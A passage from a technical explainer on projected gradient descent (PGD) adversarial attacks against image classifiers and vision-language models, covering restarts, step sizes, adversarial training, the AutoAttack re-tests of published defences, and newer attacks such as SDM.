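4. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Clip every value of x + δ to the valid pixel range.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until T steps are complete.
7. Repeat lines 1 to 6 from R random points and keep the worst case for the model. That is a perturbation that changes the label, if any run found one, and otherwise the one with the highest loss.

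Lines 2 to 5 fit into one formula:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Π is the projection, which replaces a forbidden image with the nearest permitted one. Because the cap applies to each value separately, clipping the values one by one gives the nearest permitted image. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a colour value that began at 100 and has reached 107 would go to 109 at the next step, and the projection lowers it to 108.

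The number of steps has to suit the step size. A value that starts at one end of its range must travel 2ε to reach the other, so if T × α is smaller than 2ε, the attack can't reach some corners from some random starting points. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 at a budget of 8, which covers 14 of the 16 units. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original number was too small.

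### A worked example

A loss with only two input values shows what the extra steps and the random start contribute. Let both values range from −1 to 1, and let

L(a, b) = a + b − 3ab.

The slope with respect to a is 1 − 3b, and the slope with respect to b is 1 − 3a. Both slopes are 1 at the origin, so FGSM with a budget of 1 moves to (1, 1), where its linear approximation gives a loss of 2, up from 0. The actual loss there is −1. The attack has lowered the loss because the product term, which is zero at the origin, outweighs the other two terms at (1, 1).

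PGD from the origin with α = 0.25 does little better. Its first two steps lead to (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). At the second point both slopes are −0.5, so the next step returns to (0.25, 0.25). The attack then alternates between these two points forever, with losses of 0.31 and 0.25. Because a and b start equal and always receive the same step, they stay on the line a = b, where the highest loss is 1/3. A smaller step would get closer to that value, but no step size would exceed it.

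A slightly different start breaks the tie. From (0.2, 0), PGD with the same step size reaches a corner in six steps:

| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.25 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.75 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |

b changes direction at the second step because its slope has become negative. From the fourth step on, the projection holds a at 1 while b keeps moving. The final loss of 3 is the maximum over the square. The opposite corner, (−1, 1), has the same loss, and a run that starts at (0, 0.2) ends there.

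A random start doesn't always help. With α = 0.25, about 12% of the starting points in the square lead to endless oscillation, as the origin does. Two independent starts both fail about 1.4% of the time, and three all fail about 0.2% of the time. More generally, if a single run succeeds on an image with probability p, then R independent runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. For p = 10%, twenty runs raise the chance of success to 88%.

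### What 100,000 restarts found

Running PGD from many starting points and comparing the results is a way to study a loss surface with too many dimensions to plot (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they drew 100,000 random starting points within the budget and ran PGD from each until the loss stopped rising. They repeated this on networks with ordinary training and networks trained against PGD, for two million runs in all.

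For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. In a smaller experiment with 20 runs per image, the loss levelled off after a few steps.

However, the runs had not all reached the same peak. The distances between their endpoints were about what one would expect between random points within the budget, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle, as it does between the two best corners of the worked example, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss surface therefore seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, so finding any one of them is nearly as good for an attacker as finding them all.

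How much this rules out depends on what share of starting points lead to a peak. If more than 0.003% of them had led to a much higher peak, 100,000 runs would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it. With 20 restarts, the share would have to be about 14% for the same chance. Peaks reached from a smaller share of starting points can easily go unnoticed. Ten images are also too few to show what happens on unusual ones.

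### The universal first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these experiments that an attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better maxima than PGD. Such attacks are called first-order because they use only first derivatives. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists all first-order attacks, which is why Mądry and colleagues described PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary. They compared limiting the kind of information an attacker uses to the practice in cryptography, where a proof of security usually covers only attackers with limited computing power.

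Their further tests fit the conjecture. The PGD-trained networks did no worse when attacked with Carlini and Wagner's loss function than with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps on Carlini and Wagner's loss and 45.8% after 20 steps on cross-entropy.

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum, though not necessarily the highest one, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the step size shrinks. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, a squared-error loss and random weights, as at the start of training, and it limits the perturbation to a small Euclidean length. The hidden layer's width must also grow like the number of inputs to the power 2.5, which for a CIFAR-10 image means more than 500 million units, ignoring constant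 factors.

The conjecture also leaves several ways for another attack to beat PGD. It does not cover gradient-free methods, or the isolated peaks in the loss that Mądry and colleagues conceded might exist. It assumes that PGD is run well, and later re-tests of published defences showed that a fixed step size can be a poor choice. The experiments behind it covered particular networks, and a defence can give a network a more unusual loss surface.

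PGD can appear to have converged and still miss adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an ensemble of CIFAR-10 classifiers whose designers had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.01. PGD reduced accuracy to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. More steps made no difference, which suggested that the attack had converged, but three repeats lowered accuracy to 7%. The testers then ran the B&B attack on the images that had survived PGD. B&B also uses gradients, but it starts from a heavily perturbed image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. After a few repeats, accuracy was 0%.

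If the conjecture holds, an attack generator should not reach much higher losses than PGD with enough steps and restarts, because it learns from the same gradients that PGD uses. If a generator does reach much higher losses, the tester should first rerun PGD with more steps and restarts.

### Accuracy and cost per image

Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained networks with attacks of increasing strength, using perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The number of gradients computed per image is the number of steps times the number of starting points.

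| Test set | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
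| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

The returns from computing more gradients diminish quickly. On MNIST, the first gradient lowers the model's accuracy by 3.2 points, and the last 1,200 lower it by 1.1 points. The strongest attack needs up to 20 million forward and backward passes for the 10,000 test images, equivalent to up to 333 epochs of ordinary training on MNIST's 60,000 training images. The 20-step attack on CIFAR-10 needs the equivalent of at most four epochs of ordinary training on that dataset.

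Restarts on MNIST matter more than the tight clusters of final losses suggest. At 40 steps, 20 restarts lower accuracy by 2.8 points, so on about 280 images one run failed and another succeeded. This is compatible with the tight clusters, because a small difference between two peaks determines whether the attack works when the loss is close to the point at which the label changes. Also, if only 3% of images behave like this, five chosen at random will usually include none of them.

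For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues reported no results with restarts. They wrote that other settings made no significant difference, but a much larger search found more errors in another model. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy under attack was 57.4%, or 57.2% with 100 steps and no restarts. An outside tester, Marius Mosbach, then used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, up to 100,000 gradients per image, and got 52.9%. That test covered only 1,000 images, so chance could account for a few points of the difference. The result still suggests that more restarts might lower accuracy even when more steps no longer do.

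Undefended networks need far less effort. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, after ordinary training, had 95.2% accuracy on clean images, 32.7% under FGSM, 4.1% under seven-step PGD and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. An attack generator that fools such a network on 90% of the images has therefore beaten FGSM but not a PGD attack with seven gradients per image. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, a generator that left 91% accuracy would beat 100-step PGD from one start and lose to 40-step PGD with 20 restarts. A claim to have beaten PGD means little without the number of steps and restarts. (Mądry and colleagues also released their networks as a public challenge, so that others could try stronger attacks.)

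Running time can grow more slowly than the number of gradients. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attacked models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Episodes took about 2.5 times as long under FGSM as without an attack, and about ten times as long under ten-step PGD. PGD computed ten times as many gradients as FGSM but made episodes only about four times as long, presumably because much of the time went into running the model and the simulated robot, which took the same time under either attack.

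### Following an attack step by step

Robust accuracy records only whether an attack succeeded, not when. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study from August, recorded the whole path of 20-step PGD on a small network and the Fashion-MNIST dataset, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. He compared a network with ordinary training with two that he had trained against PGD, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. To measure robust accuracy he used three restarts and kept the worst case for each image:

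| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

To trace PGD's paths, Durgule ran it from a single random start on 3,000 images that each model classified correctly. The loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were nearly the same, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a perturbation budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness and that the number of steps before the first wrong label separates the models better.

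The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1. The two networks differ by only 2.3 points in robust accuracy at that budget, so one should expect similar curves. The 60-point difference appears at 0.2, which the curves don't cover. The comparison does show that a loss curve at one budget cannot predict robustness at a larger one, but it is hard to conclude more from one dataset and one small architecture.

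The network with ordinary training usually failed at the first step, so the remaining 19 steps added nothing to its measured error rate.

### Dropping images that are already broken

A tester who wants only the robust accuracy can stop attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. One successful perturbation proves that the model isn't robust on that image, and raising the loss further would not change the robust accuracy. The tester therefore skips images that the model misclassifies without an attack, and after each restart removes the images on which the attack succeeded.

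The number of gradients this saves depends on the model. For Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the strongest attack needs 2,000 gradients per image without dropping. Dropping lowers the average only to about 1,800, because about 90% of the images are still classified correctly after every restart. On their CIFAR-10 network, the 20-step attack with 20 restarts would need 400 gradients per image without dropping. At most 45.8% of the images would remain after the first run, so dropping would lower the average to under 192. For the undefended version, where 3.5% remain, the average would be about 32. Stopping within a run at the first wrong label would lower it further.

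The surviving images thus account for most of the cost. Some of these runs also end in loops like the one in the worked example. A PGD step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns exactly to an earlier point will repeat itself and can stop without any loss of accuracy. This is the idea behind Doldo and colleagues' *Stop Walking in Circles!*

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that giving every image the same number of steps is unreasonable because some images are much harder to attack than others. It gives a lower priority to the hardest ones, which may survive even 2,000 steps. It also calls random starting points sub-optimal and says they slow the test down. Giving up on hard images can change the result, unlike dropping broken images or stopping loops. Mosbach's test with 1,000 restarts suggests that some images are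 broken only after a very long search.

An attack generator uses the same amount of computation on every image, whereas PGD can stop as soon as an attack succeeds. A study that times a generator against PGD running every step and restart on every image therefore overstates the generator's advantage, especially on undefended models, where PGD could have stopped almost immediately.

### Training with PGD

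For adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on every batch of images, with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They started each run from a random point but didn't restart within a batch, because each image gets a new starting point in the next epoch.

Each update of the weights treats δ as fixed, although the worst δ changes with the weights, so it isn't obvious that this procedure lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem covers this case. If the loss is smooth and a single δ maximises it, then the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss with that δ held fixed. Changing the weights slightly also moves the worst δ, but the loss is flat near its maximum, so that movement has no first-order effect on the worst-case loss.

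Neither condition holds exactly for these networks. Their components are not differentiable everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate local maximum. If it finds a lower peak, the update reduces the loss there but may not reduce it at a higher peak. As evidence that the method works anyway, Mądry and colleagues report experiments in which the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

After PGD training, the wide CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Robustness also depended on network size. With PGD training, a narrower network reached 43.7% under the same attack, and some very small networks gave the same label to every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

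Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes eight passes per update instead of one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that training Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network this way takes about four days on one Titan X graphics card. With one-eighth as many passes, ordinary training would take about half a day.

A careful implementation of seven-step PGD training can take less than eight times the compute of normal training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measures compute in forward passes. A normal training update takes about three, because its backward pass needs about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. A PGD step takes only about two, because its backward pass needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. An update with ten PGD steps and a more elaborate loss takes 27 forward passes, nine times as many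 as a normal update. With seven steps and the plain loss, the same count gives 14 + 3 = 17, or 5.7 times as many. The epoch times that Wong and colleagues measured were close to eight times the normal length, which suggests that their code didn't skip the weight gradients during PGD steps.

Training with PGD takes seven or ten gradients per image, whereas a thorough test may use thousands. A faster attack generator can therefore save much less computation per image in training than in testing, although training involves far more images.

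### PGD on vision-language models

PGD needs a gradient with respect to the input but not a classifier, so researchers also use it on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) uses a version of PGD that needs no correct label. This version pushes the model's internal representation of the changed image as far as possible from that of the original, with 100 to 500 steps at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The random start is essential here because the distance is zero at the original image, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and an attack that started there would never move.

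Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used white-box PGD against LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They attacked 500 images with accompanying questions, using five steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. At a budget of 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% and Llama's from 42.8% to 33.0%. Llama lost less accuracy than LLaVA at large budgets, which they interpreted as greater robustness.

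Fox and colleagues' own figures give reasons to doubt the strength of the attack. Llama's accuracy under attack was 33.0% at 8/255, 36.2% at 16/255 and 37.4% at 128/255. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a thorough attack could not become less effective as the budget grows. Some of the rise may be chance, since the margin of error was three to four points. But LLaVA still answered 67.4% of the questions correctly at 128/255, and Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Unless LLaVA can answer two-thirds of the questions without seeing the picture, the attack missed much stronger perturbations within the budget. Llama's clean accuracy is also a problem, because it fell short of the 75.2% that Meta had reported on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues think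 their own setup probably caused the shortfall.

Stronger attacks on these models require a lot of computation, which has renewed interest in choosing a better starting point. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random start with the output of a generator called SPARK. The task was a transfer attack, in which the attacker changes one photograph so that several open image encoders represent it like a second photograph. The attacker hopes that a model they cannot access will then describe the second photograph when shown the altered one. SPARK refines the perturbation in four passes through a small network, and a gradient attack then starts from the result.

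PRAFAttack, the strongest of the three gradient attacks tested, succeeded on 61.6% of image pairs, averaged over six models, after 300 steps from a random start. It succeeded on 63.4% after 50 steps from SPARK's output. The 300 steps took about 57 trillion arithmetic operations per image. Fifty steps should take about a sixth of that, and running SPARK added less than 0.4 trillion. These counts leave out the computation used to train SPARK on 50,400 image pairs.

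The better start still helped after 600 steps, with 70.2% success compared with 66.8%. Mądry and colleagues found that the starting point hardly affects the final loss, but they measured that loss on the network under attack. Shahgir and colleagues measured success on other models, and perturbations that do equally well on the encoders may transfer differently, so the two findings may not conflict. The main results compare SPARK with only a single random start, so they don't show how it would perform against several.

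On its own, SPARK succeeded on 53.4% of pairs from the image classes in its training data and 40.8% of pairs from other classes. As a starting point for 300 steps of PRAFAttack, it raised success by 7.4 points on the training classes and 7.8 points on the others. The gradient steps made up for most of the generator's drop in success on unfamiliar classes.

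## When PGD is run too weakly: the AutoAttack re-tests

Comparing an attack with PGD means choosing PGD's loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts, and a poor choice can make PGD look almost harmless. One CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 trains the classifier with a replacement for the usual cross-entropy loss. Its developers reported 31.4% accuracy under attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested the same kind of network with an improved version of PGD. Accuracy was 89.48% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 0.00% when it maximised a different loss.

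The conjecture that no other gradient attack does much better than PGD assumes that the attacker runs PGD well. When that assumption fails, the cause is usually a badly chosen fixed step size, a loss whose gradient vanishes, or a model that masks its gradients.

### Steps of the wrong size

Standard PGD uses the same step size throughout. Large steps cross the permitted region quickly but jump over peaks in the loss, while small steps can climb a peak precisely but may get stuck near a low one.

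Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, using seven fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which delayed this but gave no better results. The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because 950 of the 1,000 may achieve almost nothing.

### When cross-entropy goes flat

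A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. For an image with correct label y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Each class's score gradient has a weight that depends on the probabilities. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, all the weights are close to zero.

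If a three-class classifier gives scores of 5, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct, the probabilities are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The weights are then −0.053, 0.047 and 0.006, and PGD has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which class the classifier picks for any image, so it stays exactly as robust. But the second class's probability falls to about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁰, and the smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds the probabilities of both wrong classes to 0 and that of the correct class to 1. Every weight is then exactly zero, as is the sign of every slope, so PGD stays at its random starting point for all its steps and the test only measures the model's accuracy under random noise.

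The problem starts well before that. If the scores are multiplied by 10, the second class's probability is about 10⁻¹³, which the computer can still represent. But it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹³ to 1, so the correct class's weight becomes zero. The attack's gradient still has a term for raising the wrong scores, but no longer has one for lowering the correct score.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence against which 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss had little effect. Almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero. Dividing the model's class scores by a constant before computing the loss made the same attack much stronger.

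### When the gradient misleads

Gradients can also be useless because of the network's design. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the network's output jumps. The gradient gives the slope between two jumps but almost no information about the output beyond them. Running more PGD steps or rescaling the scores doesn't solve this.

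Randomised defences cause a milder version of the problem, because the gradient at the same image differs from one pass to the next. Testers usually average several gradients before each step. If a defence includes an operation without a usable derivative, testers can run it normally in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to set its step sizes automatically, so the user sets only the number of steps. The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. The attack checks its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

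At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

For example, if fewer than 15 of the 19 steps between steps 22 and 41 raise the loss, the attack halves its step size. It then returns to the best point it has found and continues from there. With a budget of 8, the step size starts at 16 and can fall to 0.25 by step 87.

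Auto-PGD also uses momentum. Each update combines 75% of the newly computed step with 25% of the previous movement, which keeps the large early steps from reversing direction completely each time.

These rules don't replace random starts. In the earlier example with the loss a + b − 3ab, Auto-PGD would still miss the maximum if it started at the origin.

### A loss that ignores the scale

To deal with vanishing gradients, Croce and Hein introduced the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. "Logits" are the scores before the conversion to probabilities. The formula is

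DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where the maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores of all. For scores of 5, 2 and 0, the loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = −0.6. For scores of 500, 200 and 0, it is again −0.6. The loss is positive only when the model picks a wrong class, so its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded. Cross-entropy has no such threshold.

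An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only DLR's numerator, max zᵢ − z_y. Its gradient doesn't vanish when the model becomes confident, but the gradient's size depends on the scale of the scores. The loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better. But DLR needs at least three classes, so testers can't use it on a model that only decides whether an image is real or fake.

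Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks, running PGD and Auto-PGD with the same 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows average robust accuracy. Its PGD results use momentum and a step size of ε/4, the fixed setting that most often worked best.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

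Replacing cross-entropy lowers average accuracy under PGD by about 4.4 points, while choosing the step sizes automatically lowers it by one or two. But the best fixed step varied from network to network, and a tester who tries only one cannot know how much further a better step would have lowered the accuracy. Auto-PGD did worse than fixed steps mainly on networks with masked gradients, where steps of 2ε worked best. Steps that large cross the whole permitted region, which makes PGD close to a random search.

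### Four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and each attack after the first runs only on the images that have survived so far.

AutoAttack first runs Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and no restarts. It then runs Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Targeting one class at a time is slower than accepting any wrong label, but it lowered accuracy further on 35 of 36 networks outside MNIST, in one case from 48.41% to 35.93%.

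The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as approximately flat and moves towards it. FAB uses the gradients of the class scores instead of cross-entropy, so it can work where the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero.

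The last attack, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, for up to 5,000 forward passes. AutoAttack includes it to find adversarial examples for models whose gradients are useless.

Testing an image that survives all four attacks takes 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 iterations of FAB and 5,000 forward passes of Square Attack. A single-start PGD test with 20 steps takes far less computation.

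### The re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them published at leading conferences. They used the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the published code. They used the same attack settings for all 49 classifiers without random components, and ran the tests on the full test set, or on 1,000 images for ImageNet.

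Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49 classifiers. The median drop, calculated from the re-test results, was 3.9 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. The largest drop was on MNIST, where one defence's robust accuracy fell from a published 64.25% to 0.00%. On CIFAR-10, the largest drop was from 66.9% to 26.93%.

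The table shows why a single attack is not enough. All the figures are accuracies, and "targeted" means Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss.

| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Replacement for cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
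| Control of level sets, CIFAR-10 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

The choice of gradient attack makes little difference on the two PGD-trained networks from Mądry and colleagues, but it determines the result on the other three. The level-set defence is the one with the vanishing gradient, and its accuracy under attack, 79.67%, is close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB failed on every image, and random search worked better than any gradient attack. A longer run of Square Attack, with 10,000 passes and ten restarts, cut accuracy on 500 images to 8.0%, so even AutoAttack's figure of 18.50% was far too high.

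Square Attack also found more errors than Auto-PGD on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied on the ninth. This doesn't contradict the first-order conjecture, which doesn't cover gradient-free methods. But it means an attack generator on MNIST could beat a well-run PGD attack without finding anything that simple random search would miss.

AutoAttack failed to lower the published robust accuracy of only one classifier, which scored 52.81% in the original paper and 52.84% in the re-test. Its developers had tested it using a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 steps per image. A gradient attack with enough computation could therefore match AutoAttack on this model.

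The corrections also changed the ranking. One CIFAR-10 defence had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, but AutoAttack lowered these figures to 36.45% and 44.04%. The classifier that Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM from a random start fell from 46.06% to 43.21%, and the one from *Adversarial Training for Free!* fell from 46.19% to 41.47%. These drops are ordinary for adversarially trained networks, and they don't overturn the conclusion that training that takes little compute can produce real robustness.

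Randomised defences did worse, as AutoAttack lowered their published accuracy in all nine tests and by more than 10 points in seven. For these models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step and left out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can return them to the correct class.

Some of the published figures came from subsets of the test set, and a few came from plots, so differences of a point or less may mean little, but this imprecision can't explain the drops of 30 points.

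### Attacks built for one defence

Unlike an adaptive attack, AutoAttack never changes its method to suit the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how the defence works.

By 2020 most developers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen defences accepted at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Almost all had already gone through some form of adaptive testing. The paper's attacks got past all thirteen using known techniques, and were simpler than those in the original papers. In most cases they cut accuracy to that of an undefended model.

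Many developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Against defences that try to detect adversarial examples, an attack often worked if it made the attacked image produce internal values similar to those of a normal image from another class. The detector then receives values typical of a normal image.

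Some of the thirteen also appear in the AutoAttack re-test, including k-winners-take-all and the replacement for cross-entropy. AutoAttack exposed both without using any information about how they worked. But the adaptive study's main conclusion was that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, and that testers can't automate this work. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

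Several defences that combined a new component with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The component had weakened the attack used in training, so the model never saw strong adversarial examples. A weak attack generator can do the same harm, as the image-only generator did in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

### Ranking attacks at equal cost

AutoAttack shows what attacks can find with a large amount of computation. A comparison with a fast generator should also consider how much a gradient attack can achieve in a limited number of passes.

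AttackBench allows each attack up to 2,000 passes per image and records the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Cinà and colleagues plot the model's accuracy against perturbation size and compare the area under this curve with the area for an ideal attack. For each image, the ideal attack uses the smallest perturbation that any of the 102 tested implementations found. A score of 100% means an attack matched the ideal on every image and every model. PGD and other attacks that need a fixed ε have to search for the smallest ε that works, so each trial gets only part of the 2,000 passes.

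On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6%, ordinary Auto-PGD 97.5%, the basic iterative method 94.6% and FGSM 62.9%. FGSM used about 60 passes, including its search for ε, while ordinary Auto-PGD used about 1,530. The basic iterative method's fixed step size lowered its score by only about three points here compared with Auto-PGD.

The choice of software could matter much more. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97.0% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the library used the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. A third version scored 77.5% on CIFAR-10, 20 points below the original. It ran five restarts by default instead of one, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller perturbations. When the number of passes is fixed, more restarts leave fewer steps for each, which can make the attack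 weaker.

No attack scored 100%, which is a reason to combine several. Researchers can add a new attack to the results by measuring only its perturbation sizes and comparing them with the stored ones. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends AttackBench for choosing an attack before testing a model.

### Making each step count for more

Another weakness of cross-entropy, besides vanishing gradients, is that a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong label. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten classes. One perturbation lowers the correct label's probability to 30.25%, but the strongest wrong label has only 20.24%, so the attack fails with a loss of 1.196. Another leaves the correct label at 34.74% and raises a wrong one to 57.45%, so it succeeds with a loss of 1.057. PGD would favor the first perturbation because its loss is higher.

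SDM (sequential difference maximization) therefore tries to increase the difference between the strongest wrong label's probability and the correct label's. It works in stages because maximising the difference directly tends to get stuck. The first stage lowers the correct label's probability. Each later stage widens the difference while lowering the probability of one of the other wrong labels, so that more goes to the strongest one. A 100-step attack has two cycles of five stages, with ten steps in each stage.

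On a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training, with CIFAR-10 perturbations limited to 8/255, SDM fooled the model on 56.87% of images with ten steps and 58.79% with 500. PGD fooled it on 56.55% with 500 steps. SDM therefore did slightly better with one-fiftieth of the steps, but this version of PGD had two known faults, its cross-entropy loss and its fixed step size. Across four defences on the same network, 500 steps of SDM beat PGD by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Carlini and Wagner's earlier method beat PGD by 3.2 points with the same number of steps.

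Across eight adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack's success rate was on average 0.25 points higher than SDM's, but SDM needed 15 to 20% of the computation. With 100 steps on one large ImageNet model, SDM reached a success rate of 70.31% in 3.12 hours on a single graphics card, while AutoAttack reached 70.52% in 111.92 hours. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the average success rate by 0.41 points.

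Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by testing them on some of the same networks and defences used in the main comparison, which may slightly inflate the results. They acknowledge that a new model may need new settings. SDM isn't always the strongest single attack, as Auto-PGD was slightly stronger on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 16/255 and above.

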